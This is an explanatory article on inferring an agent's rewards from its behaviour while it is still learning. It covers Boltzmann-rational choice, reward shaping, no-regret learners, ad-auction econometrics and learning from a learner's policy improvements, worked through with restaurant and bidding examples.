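# Inferring rewards from agents who are still learning

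## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and why learning complicates it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. An observer, who may be a person or a program, sees the agent's actions but not how rewarding the agent finds them. The observer tries to recover a *reward function*, which assigns each situation and action a number for how good the outcome is for the agent. Economists have long studied a simpler version called revealed preference. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes IRL as more general because it covers long sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

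Most IRL methods assume that the agent already acts well by its own standards, apart from some random mistakes. People in a new town or a new job do not fit this assumption because they are still finding out what the options are like, and their early choices are partly experiments. It is therefore hard to say what an observer can infer about their values from those choices.

### States, actions and values

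Suppose a woman has just moved to a town with two restaurants, a noodle bar and a grill, and eats at one of them every evening. Her *state* is everything about her situation that bears on the choice. Here, that is where she ate the night before, because she enjoys the same menu less two nights in a row. Her possible *actions* are going to the noodle bar and going to the grill, and her *reward* is how much she enjoys the dinner. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can see where she goes, but not how much she enjoys the food.

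Eating at the grill tonight makes it less appealing tomorrow, so her choice of dinner also affects later rewards. The *action value*, or Q-value, includes these effects. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then follows her policy. Later rewards count for less, because each evening of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a dinner worth 10 counts as 10 tonight, 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the evening after.

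IRL infers a reward function from a policy or a record of actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a good policy. The standard reason for inferring the reward instead of copying the actions is that copying does not carry over to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a drive across a city. A robot that has learned to turn right at one junction does not know what to do at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stops can plan a route anywhere. Social scientists often want the reward for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risks against benefits when they choose treatments.

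### From choice frequencies to rewards

If the newcomer always picked the better option, her choices would show which restaurant she prefers but not by how much. Real choices vary, and the usual model of the variation is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*. In the form that Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use, the probability of action a in state s is

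P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

For any two actions a and b, the ratio of their probabilities does not involve the sum. Taking logarithms gives

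Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = ln[P(a | s) / P(b | s)] / β.

Suppose that on ten evenings in the same state she goes to the noodle bar nine times and to the grill once. The difference in Q-value is then ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β. If tonight's dinner had no effect on tomorrow's, this would also be the difference in reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to an estimator for any number of options. The estimator takes the logarithm of each option's share of the choices, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and divides by β. In this example, it gives about +1.1/β for the noodle bar and −1.1/β for the grill. It needs at least one visit to every option because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

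The estimate is fragile because one more evening at the grill, making the split eight to two, would lower the difference from 2.2/β to 1.4/β. The observer also can't infer the overall level of reward from the frequencies, since adding 5 to both restaurants would not change the woman's choices. The frequencies can't separate β from the strength of the preference either. A woman with β = 1 and a gap of 2.2 behaves exactly like a more careful one with β = 2 and a gap of 1.1, so the observer has to assume a value for β or estimate it from other evidence.

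Under this model, the single evening at the grill need not be a mistake. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice suppose that each option's appeal shifts from day to day in ways the observer cannot see, so perhaps she really wanted grilled fish that evening. Machine-learning researchers often derive similar choice probabilities by supposing that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang proves that these two accounts, once their scales match, lead to exactly the same behaviour, so no one could tell them apart from a record of choices.

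### What settled behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited observation of an agent who always chooses optimally does not determine the agent's reward function. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this problem, which they called degeneracy, central in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to pick one candidate, but it gives no evidence that the candidate is the true reward.

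Noisy choices can rule out the zero reward. If a Boltzmann-rational woman goes to the noodle bar nine times in ten, she cannot value the two restaurants equally. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what an observer can infer about the reward from each kind of behaviour. An optimal policy shows which actions are best in each state, while a Boltzmann-rational policy also contains information about how much better they are. This advantage depends on the noise having the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour seldom matches it exactly.

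One ambiguity survives in both cases. *Reward shaping* changes the reward function without changing the optimal policy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. In the restaurant example, let the potential be 5 after a night at the grill and 0 after a night at the noodle bar, with γ = 0.9. Switching from noodles to the grill now earns an extra 4.5, a second night running at the grill costs 0.5, and going back to noodles costs 5. These look like quite different tastes. But suppose she ate at the grill last night. If she stays with the grill for good, she loses 0.5 every evening, which comes to 5 after discounting. If she changes to noodles for good, she loses 5 at once and nothing afterwards. Every other plan also loses 5 in total, because each potential she gains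 on arriving in a state she pays back on leaving it. All her plans keep their ranking, so she behaves as before.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the environment. Boltzmann noise does not remove the ambiguity, because shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the choice probabilities. Econometricians commonly deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, the cost of a new engine is specified in the model and only the rest of the reward has to be estimated from the data.

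How much such ambiguities matter depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Any of the equivalent reward functions will reproduce the same behaviour in the same surroundings. In new surroundings, they may no longer be equivalent if the reward depends on how an action turns out. Suppose the grill is full half the time, and she then has to eat at a sandwich stand. Her choices show only the average value to her of going to the grill. If that average is 5, a table might be worth 10 and the stand 0, or both might be worth 5. If the grill then adds enough tables to seat everyone, the trip is worth 10 in the first case and still 5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the odds of the outcomes change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may be worthless as a guide.

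Engineers use shaping to change how an agent learns without changing its final policy. Ng, Harada and Russell reported that well-chosen potentials can shorten learning considerably. Two reward functions that lead to the same final behaviour may therefore lead to different behaviour during learning, and an observer who watches the agent learn may be able to tell them apart.

### Bandits, exploration and regret

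The simplest setting for studying a learner is a *bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and must discover their average payoffs by trying them. The newcomer faces a bandit if last night's dinner has no effect on tonight's. Suppose her dinners average 0.8 at the noodle bar and 0.6 at the grill, on a scale from 0 to 1. She does not know these averages, and any single dinner may be unusually good or bad, so she has to spend some evenings on *exploration*, trying places to learn how good they are, before she can reliably exploit what she has learned by going to the better one.

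*Regret* measures how much reward she loses while learning. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) defines an option's suboptimality gap as the difference between its average reward and that of the best option. Expected regret is the sum, over all options, of the gap times the expected number of times the agent chose that option. If she spends ten of a hundred evenings at the grill, which has a gap of 0.2, and the rest at the best option, her regret is 2. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round goes to zero. For example, if her total regret grew like the square root of the number of evenings, it would be 10 after a hundred evenings and 100 after ten thousand, so her regret per evening would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

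Bandit problems also show how little an expert's behaviour can reveal about rewards. Once a perfect chooser goes to the noodle bar every night, an observer can tell that the grill is worse, but not how much worse. Guo and colleagues point out that this information comes from the period before she settled on the noodle bar.

However, an observer who applies the formula for settled choices to that period can mistake uncertainty for indifference. Suppose the newcomer splits her first ten evenings equally between the restaurants while she learns what they are like, and then goes to the noodle bar on nine evenings out of every ten. After twenty evenings the count is fourteen to six, and the formula gives a reward difference of 0.8/β, whereas her settled behaviour would give 2.2/β. After a hundred evenings the estimate is still only 1.8/β.

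Her later choices may mislead as well, because a learner acts on what she believes about the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a noisy learner whose probability of choosing an option depends on her current estimate of its reward, which changes as she learns. An unlucky first dinner at the noodle bar could keep her away for weeks, which would look like dislike to the observer. The researchers add that the Boltzmann formula does not model exploration. It describes an agent who sometimes fails to pick what she thinks best, whereas an explorer may try a restaurant because she does not know whether it is good.

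### Russell's question and the settled expert

The idea of learning from a learner is as old as IRL. Russell introduced IRL to artificial intelligence in a 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. According to Guo and colleagues, he asked in that paper whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

The field mostly studied the other half of the question. Two years later Ng and Russell defined IRL as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and later methods allowed for noise but still assumed a *stationary* policy, one that does not change while the observer watches. This assumption is convenient because every recorded action is then a sample from the same policy, which the observer can estimate by counting actions. It is still standard. Kang's lecture note uses data from a single fixed expert,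 and the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues also presents IRL as learning from expert demonstrations. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, earlier work assumes that people's policy stays the same even when it models them as uncertain or systematically biased.

Giles and Chan give everyday cases where that fails. A person demonstrating a task to a robot gets quicker with practice, and a listener may not know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it. People who label images for a machine-learning system may misread the instructions at first and understand them better after more examples. In the last case, the observer would see the labellers' behaviour change even though what they wanted had not.

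### Three things an observer might want to know

When an agent is still learning, "the reward" can refer to three different quantities, and the observer needs to decide which one to look for. The distinction matters little for a settled expert.

The average reward in the environment is what the restaurants actually give the newcomer, 0.8 and 0.6 in the example. Her current estimate is what she believes they give, which after a few bad evenings might be 0.5 for the noodle bar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate the two in their analysis, splitting the observer's error into the distance between the observer's guess and the learner's estimate, and the distance between the learner's estimate and the true average. More data from the same evenings would reduce only the first part. If she never goes back to the noodle bar, her own error may never be corrected, and an observer who reads her choices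 as settled preferences will make the same error.

In the models above, the reward is whatever the agent is learning to obtain, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that obtaining it makes her life go well. She may greatly enjoy a grill whose cooking is bad for her heart, or be content with poor noodles because she has stopped expecting better.

The right target depends on the purpose. Predicting where she will eat tomorrow requires her current estimate, mistakes included. A service that recommends restaurants does better with the averages, since it could then send her back to a place she gave up on too soon. Advising her on how to live requires a view of her welfare, and her choices are at best partial evidence of that.

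Researchers have tried four main ways of inferring a reward from a learner's behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner ends up choosing well, and work out how much of the reward follows from that. Others compare the learner's policy at successive stages and treat the changes as improvements. Ramponi and colleagues adapt this approach to learners who sometimes get worse in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020). Guo and colleagues use the end of exploration in a bandit problem, since a learner needs more trials to rule out an option that is nearly as good as the best than one that is much worse. The fourth approach is to infer the agent's beliefs and biases together with its preferences, so that a choice made from a false belief or a passing temptation need not count as evidence of what the agent values.

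## Assuming only that the agent ends up choosing well

Nobody watching the newcomer knows how she learns. She may keep a running average for each restaurant, follow a friend's advice, or go back to wherever the last dinner was good. An observer who assumes the wrong rule will misread her choices. It is safer to assume only that she does well in the long run, since very different ways of learning share that result.

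The usual way to make this assumption precise is to require that the learner's average regret goes to zero. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes this requirement as a lower bound on rationality. A person who always makes the best choice meets it, and so do some very simple rules. One such rule, exponential weights, starts with equal weights on all the options and picks options with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises the weight of any option that would have given a high payoff. With two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most 0.17 per round after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. To use this rule, the learner must know what payoff the other option would have given, but similar rules work when she sees only her own payoff.

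### Two kinds of learner and three kinds of error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how much of the reward an observer can recover from such weak assumptions about two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, and they assume only that her total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The second is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. In round t she chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(β R̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is her current estimate. The researchers assume that her largest error about any option in each round, summed over T rounds, is also at most some f(T) of this kind.

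A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β is not a no-regret learner, because she keeps making mistakes even after she knows the rewards. Suppose β = 5 and the restaurants are worth 0.8 and 0.6, as before. Even with perfect knowledge, she would eat at the grill on about 27% of evenings and keep losing an average of 0.05 per evening. A no-regret learner's average loss must become negligible over time.

The observer makes a new estimate of the reward in every round, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure its error in three ways. The best-response distance is the reward that someone would lose by acting on the observer's estimates. A stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards would produce in a Boltzmann-rational agent. The strictest measure compares the estimated and true rewards directly, option by option. The observer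 succeeds on a measure if the total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average error approaches zero.

| Learner | Finding the best option | Matching the choice probabilities | Recovering the reward of every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Boltzmann with converging estimates | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved possible |

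Only the hardest task in the bottom row has a proof, but that proof also gives some guarantee for the easier tasks, because an estimate within 0.01 of the truth for every option never leads to choosing an option more than 0.02 worse than the best. The conjecture by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is about speed. They expect that, without states, some method keeps the total error in the choice probabilities to the order of β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of options, however rarely the learner picks some of them.

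### Why doing well can reveal so little

The impossibility proof needs only one learner. Suppose the newcomer goes to the noodle bar every evening from the day she arrives. She has no regret if both restaurants are worth 0.5, or if the noodle bar is worth 1 and the grill 0. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer's estimates must be the same. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so even an estimate halfway between them is 0.35 from each. The observer's average error per evening will therefore be at least 0.35 in one of the two cases, however long the observer watches.

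The difficulty does not depend on this newcomer's apparent luck in settling on the best restaurant without trying the other. A more careful woman might alternate between the restaurants for the first 100 of 1,000 evenings and then keep to the one with the better average. If she were planning for a million evenings, she would alternate for 10,000. Her trial period shrinks from 10% of the total to 1%, and her average regret goes to zero as the number of evenings grows. But she alternates for just as long when the grill is dreadful as when it is only somewhat worse, so we can tell from her visits which restaurant she prefers but not how strongly.

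Many real learners experiment for longer when the options' rewards are close, and an observer who knows their bandit algorithm can use this to estimate the gap. The impossibility result applies to an observer who knows only that regret is low, and so cannot tell such a learner from the woman with the fixed trial period.

### Copying the last choice

Finding the best option is much easier. Each evening, the observer guesses that the restaurant the newcomer chose last time is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Someone who acted on these guesses would repeat her choices one evening late and lose exactly what she lost, plus any loss on the first evening, when there is nothing to copy. That first loss is at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T).

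When choices affect later situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the learner's last action in each state and give the bound |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. They use the same argument, but it seems to need a further condition, because a wrong guess at the start could lead to a state with no way back, and the loss would then be far more than 1.

An observer who needs a single answer at the end can name the option the learner chose most often. Suppose the newcomer's regret after 100 evenings is at most 10. She went to her most frequent restaurant at least 50 times, so if it were more than 0.2 worse than the best, her regret would be above 10. If her regret is at most 100 after 10,000 evenings, the margin falls to 0.02.

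This is enough for a service that only ever recommends one of the same two restaurants. It is of little use once the noodle bar closes, because the observer knows that the grill was not her favourite, but not whether she finds it nearly as good or barely edible. The observer therefore can't decide whether she should eat there or cook at home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that one may instead want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

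### Averaging a noisy learner's choices

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never stops making mistakes and makes the costly ones less often. Let pₜ(a) be the share of earlier rounds in which she chose option a. The observer's estimate is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) [ln pₜ(a) − (1/|A|) Σ ln pₜ(a′)],

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the estimator applied earlier to the nine noodle dinners and one at the grill. Early exploration pulls it towards indifference, as it did when the newcomer split her first ten evenings equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the distortion fades if the learner's own estimates converge quickly enough.

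Their bound on the error has two parts. With probability at least 1 − η, the error for the worst-estimated option in round t is at most

(2/(βκₜ)) √(2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/η) / (t − 1)) + (1/κₜ) f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

The first part is the observer's error about the learner's beliefs, and the second is the learner's own error about the rewards. Both are divided by κₜ, the smallest probability of any option, either in the observed shares or in the choices she would make if she knew the true rewards. Options she rarely picks therefore make the guarantee much weaker.

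With β = 5 again, a confidence level of 95%, and a learner for whom f(t) = √t, the two parts of the bound for the restaurants come to about 0.22 and 0.12 after 1,000 evenings. The true rewards are only 0.1 either side of their average, so the bound is too loose to be useful. After 100,000 evenings the total is about 0.04, which would be informative, but that many evenings would take more than 270 years. The bound is very cautious, though. If her policy had been stable for the 1,000 evenings, the typical sampling error in the estimated difference would be only about 0.014.

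The bound also leaves out the period before she has tried every option, which could be most of the record if there are hundreds of options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that each option gives the same reward every time, and leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary, as they do with dinners.

For someone who needs the reward in a new environment, this estimate is much more useful than knowing the favourite. If the noodle bar closes, the observer can still compare the grill with any other place the newcomer has tried. The comparison depends on knowing β and on her beliefs having converged, which fails for people who give up on a good option after an unlucky start. When choices affect later situations, the method recovers action values, not rewards. Those values include the consequences that actions had in the old environment, so they may be wrong in a new one.

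### Bidders who could hardly have done better

Economists had used the no-regret assumption a decade earlier in a setting where the observer knows much more. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. An advertiser bids the most she will pay for a click. The search engine ranks the advertisers by their bids, each adjusted by a score, and charges each advertiser the lowest bid that would have kept her in her position. The search engine knows the bids, the clicks and the payments, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser, which economists call her valuation.

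Earlier methods assumed that the bidders had reached an equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues thought this unrealistic in a market where rivals, advertisements and search habits change constantly. They assumed only that an advertiser does nearly as well as she would have done by placing the same bid every time, with that bid chosen in hindsight.

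Suppose a florist gets 100 clicks a day. The search engine can work out from its records that a higher bid would have brought her 20 more clicks for an extra $60. If she has no regret, a click can't be worth more than $3 to her, because otherwise she would have done better by bidding more. A lower bid would have lost her 30 clicks and saved $45, so a click must be worth at least $1.50. If the observer allows her a regret of $6 a day, the range widens to between $1.30 and $3.30.

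In general, let ΔP(b′) and ΔC(b′) be the changes in her average clicks and costs if she had bid b′ throughout. A valuation v and an average regret ε fit the record if

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every alternative bid b′.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the pairs that pass this test the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid rules out every pair on one side of a straight line, so the set is convex. Estimating the set is not much harder than estimating a valuation under the equilibrium assumption. Under fairly weak conditions on how clicks and costs respond to bids, the error in both cases shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of auctions observed, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Dropping the equilibrium assumption multiplies the error by only a small logarithmic factor.

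An observer can use this method to learn something even from a florist who never changes her bid, whereas the newcomer who always ate noodles revealed nothing about how strongly she preferred them. The search engine's operator already knows what every other bid would have delivered and cost, so only one number is unknown, and its scale is fixed because it is measured in money. In the restaurant problem, the observer has to find a separate reward for every option.

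The researchers applied the method to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine advertisers from one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, probably using software. For each advertisement, the researchers looked for the valuation that implied the smallest regret relative to the best single bid. In a typical account, almost 30% of the advertisements had a valuation that implied practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred valuation.

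Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisements with high regret were still in a learning phase. That is plausible, and in one example the bid was rising during the week. But regret would also look high if a click had become more valuable halfway through, or if the advertiser wanted something other than profit from clicks. Microsoft did not know the true valuations, so nobody could use the data to check how accurate the estimates were.

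### Tests in which the valuations were known

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the method because they had set the valuations themselves. They had 120 people play advertisers in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Nisan and Noti randomly assigned the five players in each group valuations of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half the groups used the search engines' payment rule. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true valuation is always best. Some players were told their valuation, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

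The players learned, as their regret fell over the session in every version of the game, but they also changed their bids more and more often. How well they did depended heavily on the valuation they had drawn. In the second half of the session, players with the highest valuation lost less than 6% compared with the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest lost more than 50%.

Nisan and Noti then hid the valuations and estimated them from the last 750 auctions, discarding the first half as a learning phase. Under the VCG rule, choosing the valuation with the smallest regret gave a typical error of 23.37%, and averaging the player's bids gave 23.38%. Under the search engines' rule, the regret method's error was 25.51%, compared with 28.94% and 30.60% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference from the method with 30.60% error was statistically significant. The weaker assumption therefore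 did not reduce accuracy, and improved it only slightly at most.

All the methods did worst on the players with low valuations, who bid too much. Under the search engines' rule, the regret method's estimate of the lowest valuation averaged 137% of the true value. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players were frustrated by repeatedly landing in the worst positions and kept trying to win. Valuations were assigned at random, so lower ability does not explain the overbidding. The players may have valued winning itself, in which case their bids reflected something they wanted other than the value of a click.

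A follow-up, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), averages all the candidate valuations instead of choosing the single one with the least regret. It weights each valuation by exp(−λ × regret), so valuations that imply more regret count for less. The constant λ sets how quickly the weights fall as regret rises.

A two-player game illustrates the method. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Up pays the first player an unknown amount x against Left and nothing against Right, and Down pays 9 or 10. In one session, the first player chose Down 89% of the time, while the opponent chose Left 68% of the time. If x were 13, the first player's regret would be only 0.12 per round, the lowest for any whole number. Regret would rise slowly for smaller values of x, to 0.33 at x = 10, and steeply for larger ones, to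 3.9 at x = 20, where the player should have chosen Up every time. The player is therefore much more likely to have overlooked the mistake if x is below 13 than if it is above. With λ = 3, the weighted average of the possible values of x is 10.2, and the true value was 10.

The weighted average also did better across 108 sessions of such games, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 2.29, compared with 3.25 for the least-regret method and 3.41 for equilibrium. In the advertising experiment, its error under the VCG rule was 4.2 coins, compared with 6.3 for the least-regret method. Under the search engines' rule, its error was 5.1 coins, compared with 8.0 for the least-regret method and almost 10 for each of the two equilibrium methods.

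These errors look large compared with those of a very crude guess. Someone who knew the range of valuations and guessed the middle one, 33 coins, for every player would have had a typical error of 8.5 coins and been within 6 coins 60% of the time. The least-regret method was within 6 coins for 63% of players under the VCG rule and 57% under the search engines' rule, so it hardly improved on the guess. The weighted average was that close for 82% under both rules. Averaging pulls estimates towards the middle of the range, which helps when the true valuation lies there, but Nisan and Noti found that changing the range made little difference in the two-player games.

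### Predicting what happens when the market changes

A search engine wants to know valuations partly to predict how advertisers would respond to a change in the market. According to Hartline, a 2021 paper by Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis showed that a regret-based method predicted bidding in new conditions, such as a change in the supply of advertising space, better than classical methods did. This is more encouraging than the results for the restaurants. A florist's value for a click can stay the same when the number of advertising slots changes, and the search engine can calculate what each bid would bring under the new conditions.

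Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extended the approach from auctions to other kinds of competition. They studied Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, where large sellers change their prices often and may use software to do it. They assumed that no seller could have made systematically more profit by sticking to one price for each level of cost, and asked which costs would fit the observed prices. This again gave a range. They estimated that the largest sellers' costs were $56 to $90 below the prices on centralised resale platforms, and that the sellers made an average of $21 to $51 on each phone.

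Lomys and Magnolfi allow for sellers who are still learning. Computer scientists have proved how quickly regret falls under many learning algorithms, and the researchers use these limits to decide how much regret to allow for in a record of a given length. This allowance widens the range of possible costs they infer for the sellers. The approach suits markets with many sellers better than those with a few, where software may learn to keep prices high. A colluding seller gives up short-term profit, and an observer who assumes low regret could mistake that for a high cost.

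### Paying the learner to reveal more

The impossibility result applies to an observer who only watches the agent. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the observer offer payments for particular actions, and prove that this is enough to recover how much any no-regret learner prefers one action to another.

Raising the payment for eating at the grill until the newcomer starts going there won't reliably show how much better the noodle bar is, because a no-regret learner may respond to the whole history of payments and not just to today's offer. If the noodle bar is better by 0.2, a voucher worth slightly more than 0.2 may not make her switch. If earlier vouchers have left her well ahead of what either restaurant alone would have given her, she can choose almost anything for a while and still have low regret.

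Zhang and colleagues have the observer play against the learner. She tries to maximize her enjoyment plus the payment, and the observer adjusts the payments to minimize that total. The observer does best by cancelling out her preferences, since any option that was still better than the rest would attract her. Over time, the average payments therefore approach the negative of her rewards, plus a constant. If the average payment for the grill ends up 0.2 higher than for the noodle bar, she values the grill 0.2 less. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

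The method works without any knowledge of how she learns, and it measures how large the differences in her enjoyment are, which an observer would need to know in a new environment. But it requires an observer who can change her incentives for a long time and who knows how the payments convert into her enjoyment.

### Several people who each know part of the answer

Where payments are impossible, observing a wider range of behaviour can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines records from several people, none of whom acts optimally. The observer declares a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function is feasible if everyone's shortfall under it is within their limit. This is the same kind of test as for the florist's valuation, but it covers long sequences of decisions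 and several people at once. A no-regret learner with a known f(T) also fits this scheme, since her average shortfall is at most f(T)/T.

Adding a person can only shrink the set of feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can become informative even if nobody is nearly optimal. For example, several drivers might each know one shortcut. If a reward function made one shortcut worthless, the driver who uses it would look worse than the declared limit, so the observer can reject that reward function. With enough drivers, the records can cover all the shortcuts even though each driver knows only one.

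One test of this used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew what to do at one portal and ignored the rest. The test measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that assumes noisy but sensible choices barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned to reward what the demonstrators did most often, including their shared mistakes.

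They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools, using demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

A flat reward, which is the same whatever the agent does, still passes every test of this kind. To rule it out, Kim and colleagues assume that some baseline behaviour, such as acting at random, is clearly worse than the demonstrations, and choose the feasible reward that separates the two most. Their guarantee is also limited to making the right policy optimal in the same environment, so the chosen reward may not work in another.

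The main practical difficulty is setting the limits. The observer rejects the true reward if they are too strict and accepts almost any reward if they are too loose. Kim and colleagues admit that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tightening them gradually while checking the results. They can also use comparisons, where the observer knows that one person performs better than another. A single learner may supply such comparisons without anyone rating her, if her later behaviour is better than her earlier behaviour.

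## Inferring the reward from how the policy changes

A change in how the newcomer chooses is evidence of what she wants. Suppose she goes to the noodle bar on half her evenings in March and on three-quarters of them in April. An observer who knows how she learns from experience can infer the rewards behind this shift. Knowing how she learns is a much stronger assumption than supposing that she ends up choosing well, but it may let the observer infer her rewards from a single improvement, long before her choices settle.

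Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, introduced this approach with a story about a board game. Alice, who is Japanese, learns the game by playing against her grandfather, and after a few games she can beat him. Her friend Bob watches, but he speaks no Japanese, so nobody can explain the rules to him. The grandfather is no expert, so copying Alice after those few games would make Bob a mediocre player. But if Bob can work out what she is trying to achieve from the way her play improves, he may be able to beat them both.

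### Working backwards from one improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner wants both reward and variety. In each state she gets a bonus of α times the *entropy* of her policy, a measure of how unpredictable her choice is. Let π₁ be her current policy. The value of an action is its reward plus everything she would collect afterwards, bonuses included, if she kept to π₁:

Q₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q₁(s′, a′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)],

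where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from π₁. In a *soft policy improvement*, she then adopts the new policy

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) over all the actions. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, but it uses out-of-date values. The learner picks each action according to what it would be worth if she went on behaving in the old way.

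To find the reward, the observer takes the logarithm of the new policy and multiplies by α:

α ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − α ln Z(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the value of the action, less an amount that depends only on the state. Subtracting such an amount from the values is what reward shaping does, with α ln Z(s) as the potential. So α ln π₂ is itself the value, under the old policy, of a shaped reward r̄, and it must obey the same equation as Q₁:

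α ln π₂(a | s) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[α ln π₂(a′ | s′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)].

The average of ln π₁ − ln π₂, with actions drawn from π₁, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₁‖π₂), which measures how far the policy has moved. Rearranging gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁‖π₂) at s′].

The observer must know both policies, α, γ, and where each action leads, but needs only one improvement.

### An outing with two decisions

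Suppose the newcomer first walks to either the market or the harbour, then picks one of two food stalls there. The walks themselves give no reward. One market stall gives a reward of 1, and the other three stalls give 0. She starts by making every choice at random. We set α = 1 and γ = 0.9.

A random choice at the market earns 0.5 on average, which is worth 0.45 after discounting. The variety bonus is the same at both places, so the market is worth 0.45 more than the harbour. Under her improved policy, she therefore goes to the market with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.45)), or 0.611. Once there, she picks the good stall with probability 0.731. At the harbour she still chooses at random.

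For the walk to the market, the observer adds ln 0.611, which is −0.493, to 0.9 times the divergence at the market (0.120) and gets −0.385. Her behaviour at the harbour has not changed, so the inferred reward for walking there is ln 0.389, or −0.943. Neither walk has any true reward, and the totals for whole outings show that the inferred values differ from zero because of shaping.

| Outing | Recovered reward for the walk | Recovered reward for the stall | Discounted total | True total |
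|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, good stall | −0.385 | −0.313 | −0.667 | 0.9 |
| Market, bad stall | −0.385 | −1.313 | −1.567 | 0 |
| Harbour, either stall | −0.943 | −0.693 | −1.567 | 0 |

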